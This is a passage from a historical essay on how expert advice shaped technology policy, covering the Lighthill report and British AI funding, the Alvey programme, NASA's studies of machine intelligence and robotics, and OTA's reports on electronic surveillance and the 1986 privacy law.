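Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, argued that B should stand for basic research, whose purpose was to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not engineers or biologists had an immediate use for them. He wrote that this research had produced most of the field's new ideas and programming languages, and that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and used heuristics to deal with it. He added that working out how to express human knowledge in a program was a scientific problem in its own right. Lighthill had also suggested that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

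He then conceded that much British work was about seven years behind the three leading American laboratories, and that there were so few first-class people that spending £1 million at once would be a waste. He wanted to send young researchers to the United States, support a few good individuals for five to seven years, and buy a PDP-10.

Michie compared Edinburgh's robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers use to test aerodynamic theory. He argued that this theory, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of bird flight. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' papers and named them in the survey but had not consulted them, and that he had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robotics. Michie also restated the case for the American computer, which probably made him look less disinterested.

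The other two replies the council published favoured Lighthill, which showed that Michie's field was divided. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities, too vague for anyone to have a policy about. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a colleague of Michie's who had moved to Edinburgh to work with him, agreed that the main value of AI lay in what it could teach about the human mind, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work.

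The sharpest criticism came from outside the collection, in John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. McCarthy, of Stanford University, had given artificial intelligence its name. He wrote that Lighthill's categories left no room for the field's main aim, which was to study the structure of information and problem solving independently of applications and of how animals or people solve problems. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer. McCarthy also disputed Lighthill's comparison of AI with the automatic landing of aircraft, which conventional engineers had already achieved using radio beams and a clear runway. A machine would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by eye and notice cows on it.

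McCarthy acknowledged problems in the field, which he judged "only moderately successful". He wrote that too many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and then reported that it had done so, without explaining how. He added that others had announced dates for achievements based on general schemes that turned out not to work.

Lighthill and his critics disagreed mainly about whether any principles of intelligence hold across many tasks. Needham could name one (a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about efficient search) and doubted that there were many more. Nobody could settle the question in 1973, so the two sides were in effect arguing about how long a funder should wait for an answer.

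In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, and that Lighthill, a leading expert on fluids, answered that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC left the exchange out of the broadcast, though it shows how impatient Lighthill was with slow progress in research.

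### Did Lighthill cause Britain's AI winter?

The usual account is that the Lighthill report started Britain's "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in the field collapsed. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, calls the report's impact "seismic" and writes that money for basic AI research quickly dried up as a result. The archive that republished the symposium blames the report for a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. Neither gives funding figures. Without the council's AI grants for each year before and after 1973, nobody can say how large the cut was or when it began.

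The council presented the survey it commissioned from Lighthill as independent, but Agar shows that it had given him a preliminary steer. He also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Anyone who knew this could have guessed how he would judge research that was neither useful engineering nor biology. To that extent, the report legitimized doubts the council already had.

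In 1972 the council published a review of its computing policy, in which a panel of computer professionals recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Longuet-Higgins thought the panel's reasoning very poor. Still, the council could choose between a favourable opinion from its own specialists and an unfavourable one from Lighthill, and the field did not get special encouragement. This is the best evidence that Lighthill made a difference. Without his survey the council would have found it harder to ignore the panel, though it could still have refused the computer on grounds of cost.

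The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, found that the Edinburgh group's concentration of talent, its publicity and its preference for research over teaching attracted hostility from departments with heavy teaching loads. Within the group, according to Bushell, researchers competed for computer time and argued about who should do the administration. Gregory, who had been doing much of it, left in 1970, before Flowers approached Lighthill. The university considered giving Longuet-Higgins a separate department, and he moved to Sussex in 1974. The report must have made these quarrels worse, but the group would probably have broken up in some way without it.

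In November 1982 Lighthill wrote to John Kingman, who by then chaired the council, that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He said that the university's principal at the time would confirm this and that the previous principal had agreed. Lighthill was defending his own record and blaming a man with whom he had quarrelled in public, but his claim has some support. Edinburgh did get an American computer, and in the late 1970s David Warren and his colleagues used it to write a fast and widely copied version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The report may have delayed the computer by a few years, but AI work at Edinburgh continued.

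Lighthill's report probably had a direct influence on the council's refusal to expand AI research in the mid-1970s, but "caused" is too strong because the council was already inclined to refuse. The report's indirect influence may have mattered more. Academics outside AI lost confidence in the field, and Britain began no major new AI initiative until 1982.

### Alvey and the return of AI under another name

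Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason, prompted the British reversal. Japan's government presented the project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and the British delegation came home alarmed. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, was already looking for ways to help the British computer industry. In 1982 the Department of Industry set up a committee under John Alvey, a senior engineer at British Telecom, to recommend a response.

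Alvey's committee reported within the year. It proposed a five-year programme, costing about £350 million, in which firms, universities and government laboratories would work together on chips, software engineering, human-computer interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The committee wanted the state to pay 90 percent of a firm's costs if the firm would share its results widely. Margaret Thatcher's government, which disliked subsidising industry, approved most of the plan in 1983 but limited the state's share of firms' costs to half. The industry department, the defence ministry and the research council together provided about £200 million, and firms were to provide the other £150 million.

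Knowledge-based systems were artificial intelligence under another name. According to the archive's introduction to the *Lighthill Report*, the research council had held a meeting on them in September 1982 and accepted its findings, which became the knowledge-based systems part of the Alvey programme. The new label avoided a term with a bad reputation. It also described the kind of program that Lighthill had said would work, one that succeeds in a narrow area because its designers have built expert knowledge into it. In a 1986 interview he said that AI had developed very much as he had forecast.

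Some of the people were the same too. Needham, who had wanted to forget the label "artificial intelligence" in 1973, wrote a report on British AI research with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in October 1982. According to Agar, they recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Their recommendation supports Lighthill's claim that Edinburgh was worth investing in, but also suggests it had been short of both in the meantime.

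The Alvey report meets most of the tests of influence. It came before the decision, the programme carried the name of the committee's chairman, and ministers followed the report's plan closely except on the subsidy. It is less clear what would have happened without the report. Ministers were worried about Japan and the industry was lobbying for help, so some kind of programme was likely. The committee probably deserves credit for the programme's scale, the insistence on joint projects and the inclusion of AI among the four subjects. The research council could hardly have paid for anything so large from its own budget.

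Research groups at Sussex and Manchester universities evaluated the programme for the government and published their final report in 1991. They found that it had met many of its technical goals and had taught British firms and universities to work together, which they had seldom done before. It had also rebuilt academic research in the subjects it covered. It did not achieve its main purpose of making the British information technology industry more competitive. The programme paid for early-stage research, but firms had to find the money to turn the results into products, and many did not.

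By then the Alvey programme had ended. In 1986 a committee under the industrialist Austin Bide had asked for a larger successor, with more emphasis on applying the technology. Ministers funded only a small one and expected firms to seek much of the remaining support from ESPRIT, the European Community's joint research programme.

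## NASA's studies of machine intelligence: recommendations without a budget behind them

Between 1977 and 1993 NASA, the US space agency, collected a lot of advice on artificial intelligence and robots. Its managers agreed with much of it, but few of the people who received the advice had the money to act on it. Alvey's committee, by contrast, reported to a minister who was already looking for a programme, and it got most of what it asked for.

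### The Sagan group

In 1977 Stanley Sadin, who planned technology programmes at NASA headquarters, asked the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs most of NASA's planetary missions, to organise a study group on machine intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan chaired the group. Its nineteen members included leading American AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston of MIT, Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University and Peter Hart. They met between June 1977 and December 1978 and worked about 2,500 hours in total, or roughly three working weeks each. NASA published their conclusions in *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979) and a full version in 1980.

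The group judged NASA to be five to fifteen years behind the leading edge of computer science. Some NASA installations still ran programs in batches from punched cards. Voyager's onboard computer had so little memory that scientists had to give up many possible targets around Jupiter. None of the forty members of NASA's advisory committee on space systems and technology was a computer scientist.

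The group's explanation for this still holds. NASA gets most of its money for particular missions, and each mission has to succeed, so the safest computer is one that has already flown. But mission planners choose the computer five to seven years before launch, so it is out of date by the time it flies. If it works, it becomes the safe choice for the next mission, and the same obsolete design can fly for a decade or more. NASA had done the same with cameras, relying on a stockpile of vidicon tubes after commercial manufacturers had stopped making them. Each mission director chose sensibly, but none was responsible for what technology the agency would have in ten years.

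The forecasts of how much NASA would save were much less precise. The group cited a JPL estimate that machine intelligence could save $1.5 billion a year by 2000, but added that the saving might be several times smaller or larger under different assumptions. Long and Healy (1980), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the range in JPL's 1978 study as $500 million to $5 billion. The upper figure was more than NASA's entire budget for 1979.

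The group also projected that by 2000 a typical mission operation would cost between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as in the 1970s. Most of the saving would come from letting spacecraft make decisions that controllers on Earth had been making. During the Viking mission to Mars, several hundred people at a time worked on planning, commands and data, and a major change of plan took about sixteen days. A rover that had to wait for instructions after each move would be active only 4 percent of the time, compared with at least 80 percent for one that could steer itself.

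These figures are hard to judge because they assumed that NASA would adopt the technology, and by 2000 it mostly had not. Controllers on Earth still wrote the command sequences for its planetary spacecraft, and the cost of operating them had not fallen by anything close to a factor of a hundred. The group did better when it extrapolated trends in computer hardware. It expected the processor and memory of a large IBM computer to fit into a five-centimetre cube within about a decade, which was roughly right.

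### What NASA did with the recommendations

The group wanted NASA to become the government's lead civilian agency for computer science and robotics. It suggested a starting budget of at least $10 million a year for a new research office, and a total that might eventually approach $100 million. It calculated the larger figure by taking the share of income that leading computer firms spent on research, about 5 percent, and applying it to everything NASA spent on computer-related work. Much of the money would go to universities, where most of the members worked, so they had the same conflict of interest as the academics on PITAC. They admitted that they were "hardly experts on federal budgetary deliberations" and hoped that Congress might give NASA something extra.

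NASA doesn't seem to have published a reply to each recommendation. The best evidence of what became of them is in later reports on automating the space station, chiefly NASA's *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station* (1985) and *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station Freedom* (1988).

| Recommendation | Later record |
|---|---|
| A large, long-term research programme | NASA spent about $23 million on automation and robotics in 1985 and $86 million in 1988 |
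| Up-to-date computers on missions, including tests of commercial chips in space | In 1985 space station managers still argued that safety and reliability rules ruled out a more commercial approach |
| Missions flexible enough to use later technology | Station designers planned connections and spare capacity for future automation |
| An office for computer science at headquarters | Headquarters had an information sciences division by 1985 |
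| Computer scientists on advisory bodies | Two professors of computer science were consultants to the station's automation committee by 1988 |
| Liaison with the Defense Mapping Agency on image analysis | Unclear |
| A study of an all-digital network for messages and documents | The station programme planned electronic mail and shared documents for 1985 and 1986 |

Most of this seemingly respectable record probably owes little to Sagan's group. Any large organisation would have had electronic mail by the late 1980s. The $86 million was worth only a little over $50 million at 1979 prices, and it covered remotely controlled robots as well as machine intelligence. The total also grew most clearly after 1984, when Congress took an interest. The reference list in NASA's 1988 report goes back only to 1985 and omits the Sagan study.

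Part of the difficulty was that Sadin planned technology, while mission directors chose the computers. The group itself concluded that mission directors had good reasons to refuse new ones. Most of its advice therefore went to a client who could fund some research but could not make anyone use the results.

### Ten percent of the space station

In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently inhabited space station. Congress saw a chance to develop robots and software that would also help American industry, and in July it used the agency's funding law to require NASA to set up an Advanced Technology Advisory Committee (ATAC). ATAC had to identify station systems that used automation and robotics not found in existing spacecraft, and whose development it estimated would cost at least 10 percent of the station's total. Cohen (1985) quoted the law's wording to a Senate subcommittee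 in *Statement of Aaron Cohen*.

The law specified what the committee had to put in a report. It did not set aside 10 percent of the station's budget or require NASA to build what the committee identified. ATAC later called the 10 percent a "suggested" share.

Cohen, the director of engineering at NASA's Johnson Space Center, chaired the committee, and its other nine members also came from NASA or JPL. He said he had chosen them partly because their organisations would have to carry out the recommendations. That made the advice easier to use but less independent. A separate panel of outside experts, run by the California Space Institute, provided some balance. Its members included Minsky and a member of the Senate's appropriations staff, so the panel had direct contact with the people who would decide on funding.

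ATAC wanted the first version of the station to use expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, to help run its electrical power, navigation, communications, data handling and life support. A mobile robot with several arms would inspect equipment and exchange parts, and designers would lay out the hardware so that robots could repair it. The committee made eight recommendations that it thought NASA should follow whatever the budget, and five more that depended on extra money.

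NASA accepted the recommendations, and the law required ATAC to report to Congress twice a year on what followed, which it did until 1993. The first report, in October 1985, described a pattern that would last. Contractors were thinking seriously about automation, NASA had appointed people to oversee it, and the astronauts supported it as long as they could override the machines. But there was no specific plan, and too little money to develop new technology and put it into use. The station programme was spending $7.25 million of its $150 million budget on automation and robotics that year, or 4.8 percent, and expected to spend 4.4 percent the next. ATAC thought it was too early to say whether NASA was complying with the 10 percent goal, since spending on early design might not reflect the station's final cost.

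NASA's 1985 report also shows where funding was missing. NASA rated technology on an eight-step scale, from a scientific principle (level 1) to equipment in full operation (level 8). Research centres worked on levels 1 to 4, which end with a demonstration of the critical function, while the station programme was preparing to install finished equipment. Most of the work in between, testing prototypes under realistic conditions and then in space, had no funding. ATAC warned that the station might have provision for all kinds of advanced technology that nobody had developed.

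The other obstacle was the way NASA counted costs. Automation makes a station more expensive to build but, if it works, cheaper to run for decades, as Cohen had told the senators. Some managers and contractors cared most about annual spending, and others about the total cost of building the station. ATAC pointed out that both groups had little reason to invest in automation, and asked them to consider the cost over the station's whole life. The managers were under pressure to keep the initial price down, and the savings would have gone to whoever was running the station in the 2000s.

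NASA's total spending on automation and robotics rose from $34.6 million in 1986 to $49.4 million in 1987 and $86 million in 1988, when the station programme accounted for nearly half of it. This is the best evidence that the mandate directly influenced NASA, although the agency would have spent something on robots anyway. Yet ATAC noted in 1988 that Congress had never budgeted for the larger programme described in the committee's five extra recommendations. NASA had also replaced its earlier policy with a more cautious one, to use automation on the first station where the technology was appropriate and mature and the benefits justified the cost, which left managers free to refuse almost anything new.

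In late 1990 Congress told NASA to redesign Space Station Freedom to save money. NASA's fourteenth progress report, *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station Freedom* (1992), says that congressional budget limits left the restructured programme "unable to comply" with its part of what Congress had intended. NASA now planned to put advanced automation into the control centres on the ground first and move it to the station later, but it had no plan for the move. ATAC had worried that the station's controllers would be less productive than those of the Space Shuttle, who had been testing an expert system for communications since 1988.

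Congress asked for the technology in one law and cut much of its funding a few years later, possibly without noticing the contradiction. NASA distributed 450 copies of the thirteenth report, of which 235 stayed within the agency and 48 went to Congress and oversight committees.

### The Flight Telerobotic Servicer

The mandate's largest product was a robot called the Flight Telerobotic Servicer. Astronauts were to operate it from inside the station to assemble structures and replace parts, and later versions were to do more on their own. NASA's accounts show $50 million for it between 1986 and 1988.

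A trial version with one seven-jointed arm was to fly first in the Shuttle's cargo bay. Its operator would sit in the cabin and feel the forces on the arm through a hand controller. Turning laboratory parts into flight hardware was slow and expensive, as ATAC had predicted in 1985. The position sensor in each joint was a problem because its materials expanded at different rates as the temperature changed. Many of the electronic parts had never been in space, and tests showed that some would not survive. Safety rules required the arm to stay harmless after any two failures, so it needed extra brakes, wiring and computer checks.

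NASA cancelled the project before the arm flew, when the work was more than 71 percent complete. The design was almost finished, the programmers had written 40 percent of the flight software, and the engineers expected to deliver the hardware in June 1993 with eighty working days to spare. NASA was shrinking the station to fit a smaller budget at the time, which is probably why it cancelled the project. In its 1992 report, ATAC could only recommend that NASA preserve the technology and pass it on to industry. One supplier had already used what it learned about packaging electronics in its commercial force sensors.

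The idea of a robot for exchanging the station's parts was sound, and the station did eventually get one. Canada kept funding the work and built the robot, Dextre, as part of its contribution to the International Space Station, where it arrived in 2008.

### A factory that copies itself

The Sagan group also led to a much stranger study. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle trace its history in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Freitas took part in the study and was one of its keenest advocates, so his account of why it failed is not neutral, but it quotes many of the people involved.

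After hearing the group's conclusions, NASA's advisory council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979. One working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough for power satellites with a capacity of 500 gigawatts. It assumed that NASA would land 100 tons of machinery at a cost of about $1 billion. The job would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made copies of itself and the copies did the same.

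The arithmetic makes the gap less surprising. One factory making about 167 tons a year would need 6,000 years to make a million tons. If the number of factories doubled every eighteen months, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, after eighteen years. If they all then switched to making solar cells, they would finish in about another year and a half. Even with a doubling time of three years, the job would take only about 36 years.

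It depends far more on whether the factory can copy itself completely. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the study's final report, calls this the problem of closure (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The factory must be able to supply all the materials, parts and assembly methods its operation requires. Small gaps become expensive as the factories multiply. If each new 100-ton factory needed 4 tons of parts from Earth, such as computer chips, the 4,095 copies in the example would need more than 16,000 tons of deliveries. The report describes a procedure for finding such gaps, redesigning the system to remove them, and checking again.

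Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, liked the idea. In a speech in San Francisco, he said he believed "the technology is presently available" and that NASA could complete development in a decade or so. The agency then spent under $1 million on a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara in 1980. Long and Healy, who directed it, listed eighteen university teachers and fifteen NASA engineers as core members.

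The directors had informally decided to avoid self-replication as too controversial. Frosch visited in the third week and insisted that somebody look at it. Freitas, Rodger Cliff, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen then left the space manufacturing team and formed their own to study self-replication.

Their theory came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out in the 1940s and 1950s how a machine could reproduce without containing an endless series of descriptions of itself. The machine follows a tape of instructions to build a second machine from parts around it, then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Von Neumann's machine used finished parts floating nearby, but a lunar factory would have to make its own from soil. In the team's solar-powered design, robots would dig up the soil, a chemical plant would separate it into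 useful materials, workshops would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts into more machinery.

The team proposed to develop the factory in three stages on Earth:

1. A computer with robot arms would assemble a second computer and set of arms from large ready-made pieces, such as circuit boards and sections of arm.
2. The arms would work from smaller pieces, such as chips, motors, bearings and gears.
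3. The arms would also build the machines that make those pieces.

NASA did not fund the first stage, though it would have been a modest laboratory project even in 1980. Frosch left when the presidency changed hands in January 1981, and Freitas and Merkle write that the new leadership chose not to go ahead, probably encouraged by resistance within the agency. Von Tiesenhausen applied to NASA for money to continue, and the roboticist Charles Rosen tried to interest the National Science Foundation, but neither succeeded. In 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

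Frosch's departure explains the timing, but the factory might well have gone unfunded even if he had stayed. No NASA mission needed a million tons of solar cells. Jim Burke, a JPL engineer, tried several times but failed to interest scientists there in a prize for the first self-replicating machine. George Friedman, who regretted this, recalled being told in meetings with the heads of two robotics groups, one of them JPL's, that the task was too difficult, would take too long and was unnecessary for the missions they had in mind. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the study was credible to its enthusiasts but not salient to anyone else. Frosch was also wrong about the technology, since nobody has yet built a factory that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

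Other parts of the summer study were closer to what NASA later did, though not because of the study. NASA's *Space Exploration* describes one team's design for a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, to launch in 2000. The spacecraft would choose its own landing sites, form hypotheses about what it found and send back only the interesting ones. NASA had already been considering a Saturn orbiter with probes before the team met. NASA and its European partners launched a mission to Saturn in 1997 and landed a probe on Titan in 2005, but the probe followed a fixed sequence of measurements, and the mission did not use the reasoning software that was the team's main contribution.

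The lunar factory proposal had plenty of readers and inspired a science fiction novel, magazine articles and a small engineering literature, including a 2002 design by Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University, which Freitas and Merkle describe. It indirectly influenced a few researchers but has not led to a programme.

### Vinge's singularity

*The Coming Technological Singularity*, the most widely read forecast in this group, was a symposium paper rather than a NASA study. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented it in March 1993 at a symposium on science and engineering in the age of cyberspace. NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium, and NASA printed the paper in the proceedings.

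Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from large networks of computers and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the human brain. His main argument, which the British statistician I. J. Good had made in 1965, was that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better successor, which could do the same. Progress might then become so fast that people could no longer foresee its results. Vinge called this point the singularity, by analogy with the places where a physical model breaks down.

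The thirty years ended in 2023, when no machine was superhuman in that general sense, but his outer date has not passed. The phrase "the means to create" is also vague, so people can disagree about when the forecast should be judged.

Vinge doubted that governments could stop the development even if they feared it, because the economic and military advantages of going ahead were too great. He hoped that research on combining human and machine abilities would offer a safer route, and suggested projects such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He did not address any of this to NASA, no official had asked him for it, and there was no decision for the paper to influence.

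Vinge's paper still had a large indirect influence. "Singularity" became the usual name for the idea, and people who wanted to prepare for it founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. NASA can take little credit for this, because Vinge had used the word in a magazine ten years before the paper, and a version of the paper appeared in another magazine in 1993. He would almost certainly have found readers without the symposium.

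### Remote Agent and the case for delayed influence

In May 1999 an AI program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. Engineers at JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center had built the program in three parts. A planner turned general goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule, and a diagnostic program compared readings from the spacecraft with a model of how its components should behave. When controllers simulated faults, such as a camera that would not switch off, Remote Agent diagnosed them and worked around them. A software error interrupted the first test, but Remote Agent had met all its objectives by the end of a second test a few days later.

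The Sagan group had recommended research on almost exactly this kind of system, one that could reason about a mission and analyse a crisis on board. People and money also plausibly connect that recommendation to Remote Agent. Minsky served on both the Sagan group and the outside panel on the space station, and Frosch chaired the steering committee for the station's automation study. NASA's technology office raised its automation and robotics spending from $10.2 million in 1986 to $25.4 million in 1988. Ames was a centre for this work. Henry Lum, who ran its information sciences division, sat on ATAC, and Peter Friedland led a 1988 study of how the station could use AI. Their laboratory later produced much of Remote Agent.

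But only the last link in the chain is strong. NASA would have wanted such software without Sagan, because a radio signal can take hours to reach the outer planets and a spacecraft in trouble may not be able to wait that long. Several of Remote Agent's main designers had developed their methods elsewhere before they joined Ames. It got the chance to fly through the New Millennium Program, which NASA had set up in the mid-1990s to test risky technologies in space before later missions used them. The program was a good answer to the problem that Sagan's group had identified, but NASA's managers could have seen that problem for themselves, and after twenty years they very likely had.

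The station mandate therefore deserves more credit than the Sagan report. It probably helped fund a laboratory that was ready when the opportunity came, although Congress had wanted the technology for a space station and it was used on a small probe instead. The lunar factory and Vinge's paper had no visible part in that outcome.

NASA also still preferred proven computers. JPL had first intended Remote Agent to run the whole mission. When the schedule became tight, managers gave that job to software adapted from Mars Pathfinder, which had already flown, and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment lasting a few days. NASA went further with Earth Observing-1, a satellite that had already completed its planned one-year mission. Starting in 2003, the agency used it to test software that examined images on board, looked for events such as eruptions and floods, and decided what to photograph next.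 The software worked well enough to take over routine operations and made the satellite cheaper to run, but by far less than a factor of a hundred.

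## OTA's computing reports and the laws that followed

NASA's advisers mostly wrote for people who controlled little money. OTA was better placed because it was part of Congress, and the committee chairmen who requested its studies could turn the results into law. In the 1980s Congress passed two major computing laws on subjects OTA was studying at the time: the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 and the Computer Security Act of 1987. But members of Congress had introduced a bill on each subject before OTA published anything from its study.

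### How OTA made a report

The chairman of any congressional committee could request a study for himself, for the senior member of the minority party, or for a majority of the committee. According to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, an archived description of OTA's procedure, the staff then considered whether they had the resources and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director took a proposal to a board of six senators and six representatives, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had equal numbers from each party, so neither could approve a study with its own votes alone. The board also reviewed the finished report before releasing it.

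For each major study, OTA appointed an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome, which met two or three times. The staff wanted a wide range of views and did not try to get the panel to agree. *Method of the Study*, an appendix to an early OTA report on medical technology, explains that panel members could suggest options and argue for or against them but did not decide the report's content. OTA staff wrote the report with help from contractors and sent drafts to outside reviewers.

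Most reports gave Congress a set of options without choosing between them, which made it easier for a divided board to approve the reports. Many staff thought the law forbade recommendations, but *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five colleagues, found no such rule. Seven of the 18 reports it examined contained something close to a recommendation. The review was more critical of how OTA handled the options. About eight of the reports barely analysed them, and project directors often said they had developed theirs by brainstorming with colleagues or just by "sitting and thinking".

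Offering options also makes OTA's influence harder to measure. If a report lists everything from doing nothing to creating a new agency, whatever Congress does next will probably resemble one of the options. A match between a report and a law is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it would be for the Alvey committee, which asked for one particular programme.

The reports also took an average of 24 months, the full length of a Congress, so a committee that asked for help at the start of one Congress could easily get its answer in the next. The internal reviewers pointed out that a late report was not always wasted, since Congress had sometimes passed a law about five years later that showed many signs of OTA's work. But most of the congressional staff they interviewed had time to read only the summary.

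### A wiretap law written for voices

The main American wiretap law dated from 1968, when electronic eavesdropping usually meant listening to a telephone call or hiding a microphone. It covered only the "aural acquisition" of a message, which the Supreme Court took to mean that someone had to be able to overhear it. The law therefore protected a conversation but not computer data travelling along the same wire. It also applied only to networks run by common carriers, the companies that sell telephone service to the public, and not to the private networks that many large firms had built.

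Robert Kastenmeier, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for civil liberties, released OTA's study in October 1985. He said then that he had requested it two years earlier, according to the House Judiciary Committee's record of his hearings, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986). The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs was a second client. The study was part of a larger assessment of the federal government's use of information technology.

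Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont had become interested in the same gap in the law. In January 1984 he wrote to the attorney general asking whether federal agents could intercept data without a warrant. The Justice Department answered that this sometimes depended on whether the people communicating had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that such distinctions were "not always clear or obvious". It suggested that agents might not need a warrant for data on the microwave part of a long-distance call, but said in a second letter that they normally would.

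| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About October 1983 | Kastenmeier asks OTA for a study |
| November 1983 | His subcommittee begins hearings on civil liberties and national security |
| January 1984 | Leahy writes to the attorney general |
| September 1984 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on privacy and electronic communications |
| 19 September 1985 | Leahy and Kastenmeier introduce identical bills |
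| 24 October 1985 | Kastenmeier releases OTA's report at a hearing |
| June 1986 | The sponsors introduce revised bills, and the House passes its version |
| 1–2 October 1986 | The Senate and then the House pass the final text |
| 17 October 1986 | The Senate Judiciary Committee issues its report on the bill |
| 21 October 1986 | President Reagan signs the law |

The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its report, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), that the legislation began with Leahy's letter and the department's reply. But Kastenmeier had made his request to OTA about three months before the letter, and the Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)*, a list of the law's documents, includes his hearings of November 1983. Kastenmeier requested OTA's study because he was already interested in the subject, so the study did not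 prompt him to take it up.

### What OTA told Congress about surveillance

OTA's *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) surveyed federal agencies' use of electronic surveillance, which gave its sponsors information they could not easily have got elsewhere. The staff sent questions to the main parts of the 13 cabinet departments and to 20 independent agencies. They left out the CIA and the Pentagon's two main intelligence agencies because the study was unclassified. Of the 142 offices that answered, 35 used electronic surveillance or planned to. Closed-circuit television was the most common method, reported by 29 offices. Fifteen used or planned to use electronic beepers and sensors, and six mentioned monitoring or intercepting electronic mail.

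The offices also reported 85 computer systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, which together held about 288 million records on 114 million people. OTA asked for figures on how complete and accurate the records were, but none of the 85 operators supplied them, and most did not keep any.

On electronic mail, OTA went through the life of a message and identified five places where someone could read it:

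1. on the sender's terminal or in the sender's files
2. on its way across the network
3. in the recipient's electronic mailbox
4. on paper, if somebody printed it
5. in the copies that the mail company kept for its own purposes

Existing law gave little or no protection at most of these points. OTA suggested that Congress could protect messages at every stage as strongly as it protected first-class letters. Congress could also treat all telephone calls alike, whether they travelled by wire or radio, and bring hidden cameras under the wiretap law. It could create a data protection board to control how agencies searched their databases. Or it could leave the matter to the courts, some of which had asked Congress for guidance.

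Fred Weingarten, who managed OTA's work on communications, brought two drawings to the October hearing. One showed the network that Congress had in mind in 1968, two telephones joined by a wire. The other was his attempt to draw the network of the near future, to which he had kept adding new services until he ran out of time. He argued that writing separate rules for telephone calls, electronic mail and electronic payments was like "trying to write with ink on flowing water". Kastenmeier's bill covered all electronic communications together. OTA's job was to set out options, but Weingarten came close to endorsing the bill when he said that this might be "the only technologically feasible approach".

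### How much of the privacy act was OTA's doing

The bills preceded the report by five weeks, but OTA's clients could learn its findings before publication. On 19 September, the day Kastenmeier and Leahy introduced their bills, the New York Times reported Kastenmeier's account of what OTA had found. His figures of 29 agencies for television surveillance and 15 for tracking devices match the published summary. He gave six for the interception of cellular calls, where the summary has five, so he may have been working from a draft. OTA had therefore shared at least its survey results with him. It is unclear whether the staff also influenced the wording of the bill, which Kastenmeier described as the product of more than two years' work by his subcommittee.

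Some people also took part in both OTA's study and the negotiations over the bill. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sat on OTA's advisory panel while he was sending Kastenmeier proposals for the bill. Mary Lawton and Frederick Hess of the Justice Department attended OTA's workshop; Lawton wrote to the subcommittee about the bill in May 1985, and Hess testified on it the following March. Michael Cavanagh of the Electronic Mail Association reviewed material for OTA and testified at the first hearing. The workshop may have helped these people understand each other's objections, which Alkin and King would call process use. But they were also meeting with congressional staff and writing to them directly, so they did not depend on OTA to bring them together.

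The best-known evidence of OTA's influence is the Senate committee's report, which quotes OTA's conclusion that legal protection for electronic mail was "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent". But the committee issued its report 16 days after the Senate had passed the bill, so the published version cannot have changed a senator's vote. Timing also weakens Kastenmeier's statement that OTA had given Congress "the intellectual groundwork for legislative solutions", because he had already introduced his own bill in September.

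The Senate committee listed more than forty organisations and companies that supported the bill's principles, including the ACLU, the US Chamber of Commerce, AT&T and IBM. Companies that sold electronic mail and mobile telephones needed customers to believe that their messages were private. Bargains over the bill's terms did more to get it passed than anything in OTA's report. The Justice Department came to support the bill strongly because it let agents seek wiretaps for more crimes and made it easier to follow a suspect who kept changing telephones. Radio hobbyists won assurances that they would not be prosecuted for accidentally tuning in to a private call, and several senators got lighter penalties for people who watched private satellite transmissions at home.

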